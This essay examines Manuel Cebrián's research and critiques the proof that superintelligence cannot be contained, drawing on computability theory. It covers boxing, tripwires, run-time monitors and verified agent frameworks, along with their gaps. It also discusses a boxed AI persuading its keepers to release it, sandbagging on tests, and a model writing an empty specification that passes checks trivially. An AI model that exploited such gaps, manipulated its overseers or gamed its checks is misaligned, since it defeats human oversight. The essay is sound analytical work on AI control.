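# Manuel Cebrián and the computability argument that superintelligence cannot be contained

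## Manuel Cebrián's research and the computing theory behind the paper

Manuel Cebrián (1981–2026) was a Spanish computer scientist who worked mainly in computational social science, the study of how people behave together by means of large data sets, online experiments and computer models. He also wrote about artificial intelligence. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, took a theorem from the 1930s about the limits of computer programs and argued from it that the total containment of a superintelligence is impossible. A superintelligence is a hypothetical machine far more capable than the best human minds in practically every field. Cebrián was the second of the paper's six authors. (He signed his papers without the accent.)

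### Career and the balloon contest

Cebrián received his doctorate in computer science from the Autonomous University of Madrid in 2007. According to his CV, he then spent about a year each at Brown University and at Telefónica Research, part of the Spanish telephone company. He moved to the Media Lab of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2009 and to the University of California, San Diego, in 2011. He then spent several years in Melbourne, at the computing research centre NICTA and at CSIRO, the Australian national science agency.

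After a second period at MIT, Cebrián went to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, where he helped set up its Center for Humans and Machines under the computer scientist Iyad Rahwan. He then returned to Madrid, first to Carlos III University and later to the Spanish National Research Council, according to his friend, the writer Andrés Ortega, on a memorial page, Online Tribute's *Manuel Cebrian* (2026). Cebrián was a senior scientist at the council when he died on 31 March 2026, aged 45.

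Cebrián's early work was about getting large numbers of strangers to do something quickly. In 2009 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, challenged teams to report the coordinates of ten red weather balloons it had placed around the continental United States. A senior analyst at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency had called the task impossible by conventional intelligence methods. About 4,000 teams entered, and Cebrián's team at MIT won in 8 hours and 52 minutes.

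The MIT team paid people for recruiting others as well as for finding balloons, which removed the incentive to keep quiet about the contest, as Pickard, Rahwan and colleagues (2010) explained in *Time Critical Social Mobilization*. The team set aside $4,000 for each balloon. The finder received $2,000, the person who had invited the finder $1,000, the person who had invited that inviter $500, and so on up the chain. Because each payment was half the one below it, the total for a balloon always stayed under $4,000. The finder received $2,000 regardless of the chain's length, so someone invited by a friend gained nothing by signing up separately. Inviting others could only add to what a participant might earn. The team recruited almost 4,400 people with this scheme in the 36 hours or so before the start.

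The team pointed out that the payment scheme could be cheated. A finder could invent a recruit and report the balloon under that name, collecting $3,000 instead of $2,000. With enough invented names, the finder could take nearly the whole $4,000. The team found no successful case of this in its data and suspected that the contest had ended too soon for people to notice the trick. It is hard to tell how much the payments contributed to the victory. Leaving aside people who signed up alone, 56% of participants recruited nobody, compared with 60–68% in most of the searches in an earlier e-mail experiment. But that experiment set a different task, and nobody repeated the balloon hunt without the payments.

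### Studying machines by watching them

By the late 2010s Cebrián was writing about algorithms as well as the people who live among them. In *Machine behaviour*, published in *Nature*, Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019) proposed a new field of science. They observed that most of the people studying AI systems were the engineers who had built them, and engineers mostly check whether a system does its job. The 23 authors wanted researchers to study these systems as biologists study animals, by watching what they do in different surroundings, running experiments on them, and measuring effects that no designer intended.

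They borrowed their four questions from Nikolaas Tinbergen, a founder of ethology, the science of animal behaviour. A driverless car changing lanes can illustrate all of them.

- Mechanism: which features of the car's sensors, steering and driving algorithm produce the manoeuvre?
- Development: how did the car acquire it, through an engineer's design choice, through training data or through its own experience on the road?
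- Function: what makes the behaviour spread or die out? Buyers, for example, may avoid cars that do not put their own passengers first.
- Evolution: what does the car inherit from earlier designs? Here the comparison with animals strains, since one software update can carry a change to millions of cars at once.

Researchers can ask these questions at three scales. They can study individual machines, comparing one machine's behaviour under different conditions or several machines' behaviour under the same condition. They can study groups of machines, such as the trading programs whose interactions have set off sudden market crashes. Or they can study people and machines together, as when a news-ranking algorithm affects what readers click on and then learns from those clicks.

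Companies keep the code and training data of their most widely used AI systems secret, but Rahwan and colleagues argued that publishing them would not be enough to explain how the systems behave. A few lines of code can specify how a model learns, yet produce a model so complicated that its own makers struggle to interpret it. The model's behaviour also depends on its data and its surroundings, including other machines and people who react to it, and the algorithm may itself change those surroundings. Even an exact mathematical account of what a system will do may be too long for anybody to follow.

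These are practical observations, and better tools could weaken some of them. The article noted progress in interpretability, the attempt to work out what goes on inside a trained model. It also said that studying a machine's behaviour does not make the machine responsible for it, though the title might suggest otherwise. It compared this to a dog biting a passer-by, where the owner is responsible rather than the dog.

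### Puzzles and scales: the papers of 2025 and 2026

Cebrián's last papers on AI apply this way of working to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. In one, he joined a public dispute about "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple had reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that these models fail when a puzzle grows past a certain size. Critics objected that the models had run out of room to write the answer. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025), Cebrián and three colleagues repeated two of the puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten times at each setting.

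In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 255 for eight disks and 1,023 for ten. To test the critics' explanation, the group asked for only a few moves at a time, each time continuing from the position the model had reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks upwards, so lack of room for the full answer cannot be the only cause. Two copies of the model working in dialogue did worse. They ran into trouble at four disks, and in most trials they moved disks back and forth endlessly without breaking the rules.

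The result for the other puzzle, River Crossing, was the opposite. In it, pairs made up of an "actor" and an "agent" must cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another's agent unless their own is present. With a boat for three, at most five pairs can get across. The Apple team kept the boat at three as it added more pairs, so it marked models as failing puzzles that have no solution. On solvable versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably brought 100 pairs across in a boat for four. That version is easier than its size suggests, because two pairs can cross and one pair return, repeatedly, until everyone is on the far side. The model had the most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. The results cover one model from mid-2025 and are weak evidence about later ones. A more lasting lesson for testing models is that the number of disks or passengers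 was a poor guide to how hard a puzzle was in these tests.

A larger project tried to replace such guesses about difficulty with measurement. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rated test questions on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of a subject, by how much of each ability they require. They then placed 15 language models on the same scales. If a question requires level 4 of an ability and a model has reached only level 2, one can predict that the model will fail and explain why. These predictions were more reliable on unfamiliar kinds of task than those of the rival methods the team tried. *Nature* published the work the day after Cebrián's death.

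Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, again including Cebrián, examined what a level on these scales means in human terms in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026). The working assumption had been that each step up a scale divides the share of the world's people who can answer by ten. They estimated that a step divides the share by about 32 on the scale for the volume of material in a question, 17 for attention and 5 for knowledge. For comprehension the figure was close to 1, so higher levels were hardly harder.

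Nobody has tested a random sample of humanity, so the team had language models estimate how the whole world would do from the results of the groups that had taken each test. To check this method, the team had the models predict the results of everyone who took a test from those of one subgroup, such as the younger participants. The predictions were off by an average of 3 to 4 percentage points on ICAR, a set of reasoning tests, and by 12 to 16 on TIMSS, an international school test in mathematics and science. The TIMSS predictions also correlated less closely with the true results (about 0.5 to 0.7) than the subgroups' unadjusted results did (about 0.83), so the models' adjustments seem to have made the estimates worse on that test. Extrapolating from the students who took a school test to all of humanity is also a much bigger step than the one the team could check.

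### The control problem

All of this work studies systems by running them, which is reasonable for a puzzle-solver but dangerous for a machine that might do irreparable harm the first time it acts. Alfonseca and colleagues therefore asked what anyone can know about a program before it runs. The two lines of research are still closely related. Rahwan lists the containment paper alongside the *Nature* article under *Machine Behavior* on his website, and the containment paper cites that article on how learning makes a machine's behavior harder to predict.

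The paper starts from the control problem as the philosopher Nick Bostrom described it in *Superintelligence* (2014). It is a version of what economists call a principal–agent problem, in which one party relies on another whose interests may differ, as a company's owners rely on its managers. Here humanity is the principal and the superintelligence is the agent. Bostrom sorted the proposed remedies into two classes.

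Capability control limits what the machine can do. Its makers might box it in by cutting its physical and informational links to the world, make it depend on rewards from humans, stunt it with poor hardware or data, or install tripwires that shut it down when it becomes too dangerous. Motivation selection is meant to shape the machine's goals. The makers might program ethical rules directly, as in Isaac Asimov's robot stories, or train the machine to keep its activities within narrow bounds. They might also give it a procedure for finding better moral rules than they could write themselves, or start from a system whose motives are already benign, such as a human brain, and extend its powers.

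Bostrom found weaknesses in all of these. A machine with the goal of maximizing happiness might destroy all life and run fast simulations of happy thoughts in its place. A machine that works for rewards might doubt that humans will deliver them. A boxed machine is useless if nobody can communicate with it, but even one that only answers questions can try to persuade its keepers to release it.

Alfonseca and colleagues set these difficulties aside and assumed the best case, in which the box holds and human experts can examine the machine inside for as long as they like before deciding whether to let it out. Trials inside the box would show only how the machine behaves in those trials. To guarantee that it is harmless, the experts would need a method that takes any program and any input and works out in advance whether running the program on that input will hurt people. Whether such a method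 can exist is a question for computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what algorithms can and cannot do.

### Turing machines and the halting problem

Proving that no algorithm can do a certain job requires an exact definition of an algorithm, which Alan Turing supplied in 1936. His Turing machine is a simple abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape and can carry out any algorithm. At each step, the machine reads one symbol. Based on that symbol and the machine's internal state, a finite table of rules determines which symbol it writes, whether it moves left, moves right or stays put, and which state it enters next.

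A very simple Turing machine moves right if the square it is reading is blank and stops if the square holds a 1. It halts if there is a 1 somewhere to its right but runs for ever on a blank tape, so the same program may halt on one input and not on another.

The Church–Turing thesis, named after Turing and the logician Alonzo Church, is the claim that even a device as primitive as a Turing machine can carry out *any* algorithm. It is an assumption rather than a theorem because it links a mathematical definition to the informal idea of a step-by-step procedure, but no one has found a counterexample. The thesis allows a proof about Turing machines to count as a proof about programs in every programming language.

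A machine's table of rules is finite, so one can write it as a string of symbols on another machine's tape. Turing used this to describe a universal Turing machine, which can run any other Turing machine when given its description and input. An ordinary computer works in much the same way, since its hardware stays the same and it loads programs as data. Alfonseca and colleagues require only that a superintelligent machine's program be able to run any Turing machine given its description and input, which every general-purpose programming language allows. Universality also means a program can take programs as input, including a copy of itself.

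A yes-or-no question is decidable if a single algorithm can answer it correctly, in finite time, for every input, and undecidable if no such algorithm exists. For example, the question of whether a whole number is prime is decidable. The halting problem is the question of whether a given program, run on a given input, ever stops.

Running a program to see whether it ever stops gives an answer only if it does stop. A program that is still running after a year may stop tomorrow. The question can be hard even for short programs. For example, a student could write, in a few lines, a program that searches through positive whole numbers for a case of aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ with n greater than 2, and stops when it finds one. This program never stops, but proving that means proving Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years.

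Turing and Church independently showed in 1936 that no method can settle every case. A short modern version of the proof follows.

1. Suppose that there is a perfect halting checker, H. Given any program T and any input I, H always finishes, and it returns "yes" if T halts on I and "no" if it does not.
2. Use H to write another program, Flip. Given the text of a program T, Flip uses H to find out whether T halts when its input is its own text. If H returns "yes", Flip goes into an endless loop. If H returns "no", Flip stops.
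3. Now run Flip on its own text. If H returns "yes", meaning that Flip will halt, then Flip loops for ever. If H returns "no", meaning that Flip will run for ever, then Flip halts at once.

Either way H is wrong about Flip, although it was supposed to be right about everything. Therefore H cannot exist. The proof does not depend on how H works, so it rules out every possible checker. Repairing H to handle this case does not help, because the repaired checker has a new Flip of its own.

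The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs and all inputs. It leaves open whether people can settle a particular case, and they often do, as with the two tapes above. For a single fixed program and input, a trivial algorithm gives the right answer, either the one that always prints "yes" or the one that always prints "no", but it can be hard to know which.

Once one problem is known to be undecidable, others can be proved undecidable by reduction, which means showing that a solution to the new problem would also solve the known one. Suppose a tool could determine, for every program, whether it will ever display the word "hello". To find out whether a program T halts on an input I, a programmer could write a new program that runs T on I with the screen switched off, then switches the screen on and displays "hello". The programmer would give this new program to the tool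 without running it. The new program displays "hello" if and only if T halts on I, so the tool's answer would also settle whether T halts. No algorithm can do that for every program and input, so no such tool can exist. Alfonseca and colleagues built their proof the same way, with harming humans in place of displaying "hello".

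## The proof that no program can check every program for harm

Alfonseca and colleagues begin by defining Harm(R, D), the checker that the experts outside the box would need. It takes a program R and an input D, which for a superintelligence is the state of the world. It returns TRUE if running R on D will harm humans and FALSE if it will not. The harming problem is to decide this for every R and D.

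A second function, Control(R, D), calls Harm and disables the run if the answer is TRUE or allows it if FALSE. Control would solve the containment problem, which is to stop R from running on D if that would harm humans and allow it otherwise.

The paper does not define harm or explain how Harm might work, because it aims to show that no version can exist. It does argue that Harm would have to simulate R in isolation so that the check itself hurts no one, but a checker could instead study the program's text without running it. The proof does not depend on this claim about simulation.

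### Theorem 1

The proof is a reduction from the halting problem that uses a two-line program, HaltHarm(T, I). The first line runs the Turing machine T on the input I. The second line calls HarmHumans(), a procedure that harms people and takes a finite time. The first line cannot hurt anyone, because T can only write on its own tape. The second line runs only if T halts. HaltHarm therefore harms humans if and only if T halts on I.

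1. Suppose that Harm exists and returns the right answer, in finite time, for every program and input.
2. Take any T and I. Without running HaltHarm, give it to Harm as the program, with the pair (T, I) as its input.
3. If Harm returns TRUE, then T halts on I. If Harm returns FALSE, then T runs for ever.
4. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist.

This is Theorem 1 of the paper: the harming problem is undecidable.

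Suppose T is the search for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem. HaltHarm is harmless with this T, because the search never stops and the computer never reaches the second line. A checker that simulated the run would wait forever. We know the search never stops because Fermat's theorem has been proved, but that proof gives no general method for checking other choices of T. The program was also harmless in 1990, but nobody could have proved it then. If the search also allows squares, it stops when it reaches 3² + 4² = 5², and HaltHarm then does harm.

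### One program or all of them

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), at the University of Cambridge, objected that engineers do not need to check arbitrary programs. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) compares the theorem to the fact that no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, which does not stop mathematicians from proving particular ones, such as Pythagoras' theorem. Likewise, anyone can predict what a program will do if it only prints "I am not dangerous" and finishes. Engineers have proved that an operating system works as specified, and they can write code in ways that make such proofs easier.

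The objection is fair, but restricting the check to one program does not always remove the difficulty. In the proof, Harm checks only HaltHarm, a two-line program, on different inputs. If a machine will receive inputs that nobody chose in advance, its makers need a proof of safety that covers all of them. They may be able to find one for a well-designed program, for example by showing that no input can lead it to a harmful instruction. No such proof exists for HaltHarm, because it does cause harm on some inputs.

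A time limit also makes the question decidable. To find out whether R will harm anyone in its first trillion steps on D, a checker can simulate those steps and watch for a call to HarmHumans(). The simulation always finishes, and the same method works for any fixed number of steps. This relies on the paper's idealized setting, in which the checker has all of D at the start and harm is a labelled instruction. A real machine receives new input as it runs, and some of that input depends on what it has already done. Within the paper's setting, though, the harming problem is undecidable only because there is no limit on when harm may occur.

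Real computers also have finite memory. A computer with M bits of memory has at most 2ᴹ possible states, so if it receives no new input it must either stop or return to an earlier state, after which it repeats itself for ever. Its behaviour is therefore decidable in principle, but even 300 bits allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, far too many to check in practice. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, distinguishes checking one fixed finite system, which is decidable but can take impossibly long, from checking safety properties across finite systems of every size, which no algorithm can do.

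### From Theorem 1 to superintelligence

Theorem 1 concerns programs in general. To apply it to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues add Assumption 2, which states that R must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, that D includes every input such a machine can run on, and that R's programming language contains the operation HarmHumans(). From this they derive Corollary 3, which states that the containment problem is incomputable, meaning that no single algorithm solves it in every case.

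For programs in general, the corollary does not need the assumption. If Control existed, one could give it HaltHarm and see whether it allowed the run, which would reveal whether T halts. The assumption is meant to extend the result to a superintelligence, and I think this is the weakest step in the argument.

A machine that can run any program need not run every program, or do harm afterwards. A universal Turing machine can run any program, but by the paper's own premise it cannot hurt anybody, because it has no contact with the outside world. A checker for that machine could therefore return FALSE every time and always be right. Adding HarmHumans() to the language makes no difference to a program that never calls it. The proof carries over to a particular superintelligence only if the machine behaves like HaltHarm on a wide range of inputs, which Assumption 2 does not imply. It would have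 to run whatever program it received for as long as that took, then do harm if the program stopped.

CSER similarly argued that engineers could build an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines. The paper quotes Turing's remark that a disciplined person with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. CSER replied that people do not carry out arbitrary programs, but choose ones that serve some purpose.

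Alfonseca and colleagues had already argued against restricting the machine. They wrote that formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets a stated specification, works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those for train scheduling. A superintelligence would have powerful sensors, a general-purpose programming language and the state of the world as its input. They thought it would need these to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change.

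This is a judgement about what useful machines will need, and the paper does not prove it. Programmers can write checkable programs in a general-purpose language, and solving a hard problem does not obviously require a machine that will run any program for an unlimited time. But developers now let AI agents write and run their own code because this makes the agents more useful, which is the kind of pressure the paper describes.

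### Blocking whatever is in doubt

Control has to allow every harmless run as well as block every harmful one. If it didn't have to allow harmless runs, the problem would be easy, since a checker could prevent all harm by blocking everything. A more useful checker might spend an hour looking for a proof that a run is harmless, and allow the run only if it found one. Given the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, this checker could allow HaltHarm to run with the Fermat search, but in 1990, before the proof existed, it would have blocked that run.

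Such a checker always finishes, and if its rules of proof are sound, it never passes a harmful program. It must also block some harmless programs, because otherwise it would be a working version of Harm, which Theorem 1 rules out. The theorem does not determine how many of these harmless programs would have been useful.

A related result, in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026), is that no fixed formal system can certify all valid behaviours above a certain complexity. Complexity here means roughly the length of the shortest program that produces the behaviour. The paper recommends giving each behaviour its own certificate, which a computer can check quickly. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) describes an older version of this idea, "proof-carrying code", in which the supplier of a program does the hard work of finding a proof and the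 user's computer only has to check it. The supplier could even be the superintelligence, since a valid proof does not need a trustworthy author. But somebody still has to state correctly what the proof should establish.

### Stopping harm as it happens

Harm and Control must return an answer before the program runs. A run-time monitor instead watches the program as it runs and blocks any forbidden action it attempts. With HaltHarm, the monitor would let T run indefinitely and block the call to HarmHumans() if T halted, without having to determine beforehand whether it would. This does not solve the containment problem as the paper defines it, because the monitor makes no decision in advance, but it prevents the harm and lets every harmless run proceed.

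Schneider worked out which rules a monitor of this kind can enforce. One of his examples forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read", and it stops the program if it tries to send a message in the second state. In general, a monitor can enforce a rule only if every violation shows up after a finite number of steps and the monitor can recognize it from that run alone. It cannot guarantee that a customer who pays will eventually receive the service, because at any moment the service might still come later.

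In practice, the monitor must also be able to stop the program, and the program must not be able to tamper with the monitor. The people who write the rule must find every way a program could break it. Schneider notes that a system may offer many ways to send a message, some of them deep inside it.

Harm to humans fits these conditions badly. A real machine has no instruction labelled HarmHumans(), and it could do great damage through messages, orders and payments that each look harmless. People might recognize the harm too late to prevent it. Sometimes stopping the machine would also cause harm, for instance if it were running a hospital ventilator. These are serious problems, and a superintelligence would presumably be good at exploiting them, but they do not come from the halting problem.

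In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (*Scientific Reports*, 2025), Melo, Máximo and colleagues combine a filter of this sort with restrictions on how engineers build the system. They accept that no method can check every possible AI. They propose starting from a small set of components that provably obey a given rule, and combining them only by operations that provably preserve it. Engineers could build infinitely many systems this way, all guaranteed to obey the rule.

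They also want every system to halt. An ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic, so it always finishes. If its input is L bits long, one could in principle test all 2ᴸ inputs. This is infeasible for any realistic L, so they suggest a "judge" program that examines each output before release. If the judge rejects an output, the system returns a harmless dummy output instead.

An agent that calls a language model in a loop may never stop, and then the judge may have no final output to examine. Melo and colleagues would add a step counter, or a mechanism inside the model, that forces the system into a final state it cannot leave. They suggest limiting the final states to about 32 so that specialists can examine each one. They also propose a penalty for elapsed time that eventually outweighs any reward. The counter seems much safer to rely on, because the penalty works only if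 the system pursues the objective its makers gave it, which is part of what they wanted to establish.

Safety can be undecidable even for programs that always halt. For example, a program could take a number n, run T for n steps, and harm humans if T has stopped by then. This program halts on every input, but it is safe on all inputs only if T never halts, so no algorithm can decide safety for every program of this kind. Exhaustive testing is possible in the neural-network example because the input length is fixed.

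Gumbau Mezquita objects that a proof about one finite machine may no longer hold after the machine modifies itself, and that no algorithm can determine, for every system, whether safety will survive the next modification. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only systems that have stopped changing their behaviour can have lasting safety certificates. But this theorem, too, concerns a method for all systems, so it does not exclude a proof that one particular system will accept only safe modifications, which is close to what Melo and colleagues have in mind.

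Melo and colleagues acknowledge that halting makes a system's alignment possible to check but does not make the system aligned, and that the main practical difficulty is defining the judge. Their article restates known theorems and reports no experiments.

### The error rate

Alfonseca and colleagues also allow for approximate checkers. They write that in the best case people would face an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in deciding whether a machine is harmful. Their proof does not establish that the rate must be positive. It shows that every checker fails in infinitely many cases, because a programmer could correct a finite list of failures by hand and so produce a perfect checker. But infinitely many failures can still be a vanishing share of all cases, as the square numbers are among the whole numbers. An error rate also depends on how programs and inputs are counted, which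 the theorem does not specify.

One work they cite, *On Approximating Real-World Halting Problems* (Köhler, Schindelhauer and Ziegler, 2005), considers programming systems in which, for every computable function, the programs that compute it make up at least some fixed share of all programs once the programs are long enough. In these systems, for any positive error rate, some algorithm for the halting problem has an error rate no higher than that at infinitely many input sizes. But there is also a single positive error rate that every algorithm reaches or exceeds at infinitely many sizes.

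Other ways of counting give more encouraging results. In *Anytime Algorithms for Non-Ending Computations*, Calude and Desfontaines (2014) run a program for a calculated time and, if it is still going, declare that it will never stop. Running it for longer lowers their bound on the probability of error, though they calculate this probability by counting possible stopping times rather than programs. They also cite a proof that, for one standard type of Turing machine, an algorithm can correctly decide whether a program halts for a share of programs that approaches 100%, but this result depends on the type of machine.

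We could not learn much about a superintelligence from any of these averages, because it would not be picked at random from the set of all programs. A machine trying to get past a checker could look for the cases where the checker fails. And a checker that blocks every program it is unsure about need not let any harmful ones through, even if it blocks many harmless ones.

### What engineers can prove

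Recent work on verification often avoids predicting what the AI will do. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, proved a safety property of an agent framework, the software that carries out the actions an AI model chooses. They used PocketFlow, a very small framework, and gave it an interface with four kinds of action. Their rules let the agent read files only inside one folder, use only approved tools and take only a limited number of steps. They assumed the AI might output any action in the interface, in any order. Using Dafny, a program that checks proofs about software, they confirmed that the framework never carries out a forbidden action.

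This is a run-time monitor with a proof that it works. The proof holds however capable the AI is, because it doesn't depend on how the AI chooses its actions. But it requires a narrow interface, and it guarantees very little if the AI is allowed to "run any command".

The AI must also have no other way of affecting the world. The proof does not cover bugs in the underlying Python software, flaws in the operating system or hardware faults. Moon and Varshney point out that the proof for seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, also leaves out hardware faults. Their method does not cover deception or manipulation either, so a boxed superintelligence might talk its keepers into releasing it without breaking any of the rules.

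The rules themselves can be wrong. Moon and Varshney had language models write the formal specifications, starting from a template of safety properties. When the template did not fit the program and the model could see the program's code, the model left the relevant field empty. The safety condition then had nothing to apply to, so it was trivially true and the specification passed every check.

Formal verification gives a 100% guarantee under stated assumptions, according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), but current methods cannot provide strong assurance about how the most advanced AI systems will behave. The assumptions include a mathematical model of whatever the system acts on, and *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on autonomous systems, stresses that the guarantees are only as good as that model. The model for a train-scheduling program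 might cover tracks, signals and trains, but a model for checking harm to humans would have to cover human bodies, economies and how people react to what they read. Alfonseca and colleagues give their imaginary checker all of this by supplying the state of the world as an input and treating "harmful to humans" as a condition that a program can test.

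## Whether we could recognize a superintelligent machine

Alfonseca and colleagues also claim that people may not know when a superintelligent machine has arrived. They argue that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it is superintelligent, just as none can decide whether it will harm anyone. They base the claim about superintelligence on a general result that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, and give no separate proof.

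### Rice's theorem

According to Rice's theorem, every non-trivial property of what a program computes is undecidable. What a program computes is the output, if any, that it gives for each input. How the program is written and how fast it runs do not matter. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it.

The proof is another reduction from the halting problem. Suppose, for example, that a checker could tell whether any given program has the property "doubles every number it receives". To find out whether a program T halts on an input I, a programmer writes a new program that receives a number, runs T on I, and then returns twice the number. The new program doubles every number if T halts on I and otherwise never returns anything, so the checker's answer would settle whether T halts on I.

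The same trick works for other properties, with some program that has the property in place of the doubling. (If a program that never answers already has the property, the programmer uses one that lacks it.)

Alfonseca and colleagues give some correct examples of Rice's theorem, such as whether a program accepts exactly one input, as a password checker should. But they state the theorem for any non-trivial property of a Turing machine, which is too broad. "Has exactly five states" is a non-trivial property, and anyone can decide it by counting the states in the machine's table. "Stops within 100 steps on a blank tape" is also decidable, by running the machine for 100 steps. Rice's theorem covers neither property, because the first concerns the machine's construction and the second its speed.

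### Does intelligence depend on speed?

The theorem therefore covers superintelligence only if a machine's answers alone determine whether it is superintelligent. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024), a physicist at the University of Colorado, argues that they do not. Fox calls any set of Turing machines a "trait". A trait is semantic if machines that compute the same function either all have it or all lack it. All other traits are syntactic, and Rice's theorem applies only to semantic ones.

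Fox argues that if ChatGPT took a year to reply to each query, people would probably think it less intelligent, even though its answers would be just as good. Fox therefore conjectures that intelligence comes with a time limit, some computable function t such that every intelligent machine finishes within t(n) steps on every input of length n. Pointless loops can slow any program down without changing its answers, so every intelligent machine has an equivalent that breaks the limit. On this view, intelligence is a syntactic trait, meaning that it depends on how the program is written and not only on its answers. Fox concludes that the paper's proof fails and that the question stays open until somebody defines intelligence more precisely.

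The conjecture is too strict because it requires an intelligent machine to finish on every input. A universal Turing machine runs forever whenever the program it is simulating does. This requirement would therefore exclude all universal machines, although Fox also cites Bostrom's view that every intelligent machine is universal. The conjecture better fits a machine that can start any program but stops after a while, even if the program hasn't finished.

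Fox's objection to the proof is sound if speed matters at all, but as Fox points out, a trait can be syntactic and still undecidable. One example is "has an even number of states and halts on a blank tape." Adding an unused state to a machine that halts on a blank tape changes whether it has this trait without changing what it computes, and no algorithm can decide the halting part.

Fox also proves a theorem about traits that are nearly semantic. The semantic part of a trait consists of the machines that have it and whose equivalents all have it too. The syntactic part consists of the other machines that have the trait. If the semantic part is not empty, and the syntactic part contains at least one machine but only finitely many, the trait is undecidable. If a method could decide the whole trait, a programmer could combine it with a list of the finitely many exceptions to decide the semantic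 part, which Rice's theorem rules out.

Fox suggests that someone might use this theorem to prove intelligence undecidable after all. That cannot work if the conjecture about time limits is true, because every intelligent machine would then have an equivalent too slow to count as intelligent, and the semantic part would be empty.

### Closing the gap in the proof

Questions about speed can themselves be undecidable. Computer scientists often call a program efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as n³. No algorithm can decide whether a program always does so. To see why, take any T and I and write a program that does the following with an input of length n:

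1. It runs T on I for n steps.
2. If T has not stopped by then, the program stops.
3. If T has stopped, the program wastes 2ⁿ steps and then stops.

If T never halts, this program always finishes in polynomial time. If T halts after k steps, the program takes exponential time on every input of length k or more. An algorithm that could decide whether any given program runs in polynomial time would therefore solve the halting problem.

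A similar construction works for intelligence. Given an intelligent program A that answers quickly, we can write a program B that receives a question n characters long and first runs program T on input I for n steps. B then answers as A would if T is still running, and with gibberish if T has stopped. If T never halts, B is just A with a short delay, so any reasonable definition should count it as intelligent. If T halts after a million steps, B answers every question of a million characters or more with gibberish. If that disqualifies B as intelligent, then a method for recognizing intelligence would solve the halting problem.

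Alfonseca and colleagues are therefore right that recognizing intelligence is undecidable under any definition that tolerates a short delay and requires good answers to arbitrarily long questions, even if speed also matters in that definition. For a wide range of definitions, this closes the gap that Fox found in their argument.

Under some other definitions, whether a program is superintelligent is decidable in principle. Suppose a definition covers only questions of up to a million characters, sets a deadline for each answer and specifies which answers pass. An algorithm could then run the program on every possible question and mark the results, although there are far too many questions for anyone to do this in practice. A definition that compares machines with human experts could reasonably have limits of this kind, because experts never have to answer infinitely long lists of ever longer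 questions.

### Fox on containment

Fox makes a parallel argument about containment. Fox defines a contained machine as one that never outputs dangerous information or reveals it while computing. A machine that writes a secret on its tape, erases it and then prints something harmless is not contained, because somebody watching the tape could read the secret. Another machine could compute the same output without writing the secret down, so containment in this sense is syntactic. Fox accepts that containment would be semantic, and therefore undecidable, if only the output counted, and reads Alfonseca and colleagues as counting only the output.

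This does not affect Theorem 1, because its proof reduces the halting problem directly to the problem of deciding harm and never uses Rice's theorem. The same proof works for Fox's definition if HaltHarm prints a secret instead of harming people. As long as simulating T does not itself reveal anything dangerous, the modified program is contained if and only if T never halts.

Fox admits that containment may still be undecidable, but for a different reason. In five experiments, the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky played a boxed AI and tried to persuade another person over text chat to let him out. He succeeded three times. This is some evidence that human guards are unreliable, but it is irrelevant to decidability, which depends on whether an algorithm exists.

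### Testing a machine instead of reading its code

People usually judge intelligence by setting tasks and looking at the results, not by reading source code. Cebrián and his coauthors tested language models this way. Rice's theorem rules out a method that takes the text of any program and is always right about what the program computes, but it doesn't limit what anyone can learn about one system by testing it. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is a stronger player than they are, even if nobody can prove how it would play in every possible position.

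Tests can mislead because a system may have seen the questions before or may do badly on purpose. Its answers may also be too advanced for the examiners to mark, though this is less serious where an answer is easier to check than to find. If a machine splits a huge number into its prime factors, a pocket computer can check the result by multiplying them. Advice on running an economy, however, might take decades to assess. Problems like these could delay the recognition of a superintelligence, and they seem a much better reason than Rice's theorem to worry about whether we could recognize one.

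### Busy beavers

To show how hard undecidable problems are in practice, Alfonseca and colleagues compare containment to a game that the mathematician Tibor Radó invented in 1962. Players look for Turing machines with n states and two symbols, 0 and 1, that start on a tape full of 0s and eventually stop. The busy beaver is the machine that leaves the most 1s on the tape. In another version, players look for the machine that takes the most steps before stopping, and S(n) is that number of steps.

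No algorithm can compute S(n) for every n. Such an algorithm would make it possible to tell whether any n-state machine ever stops when it starts on an empty tape, because a machine still running after S(n) steps would never stop.

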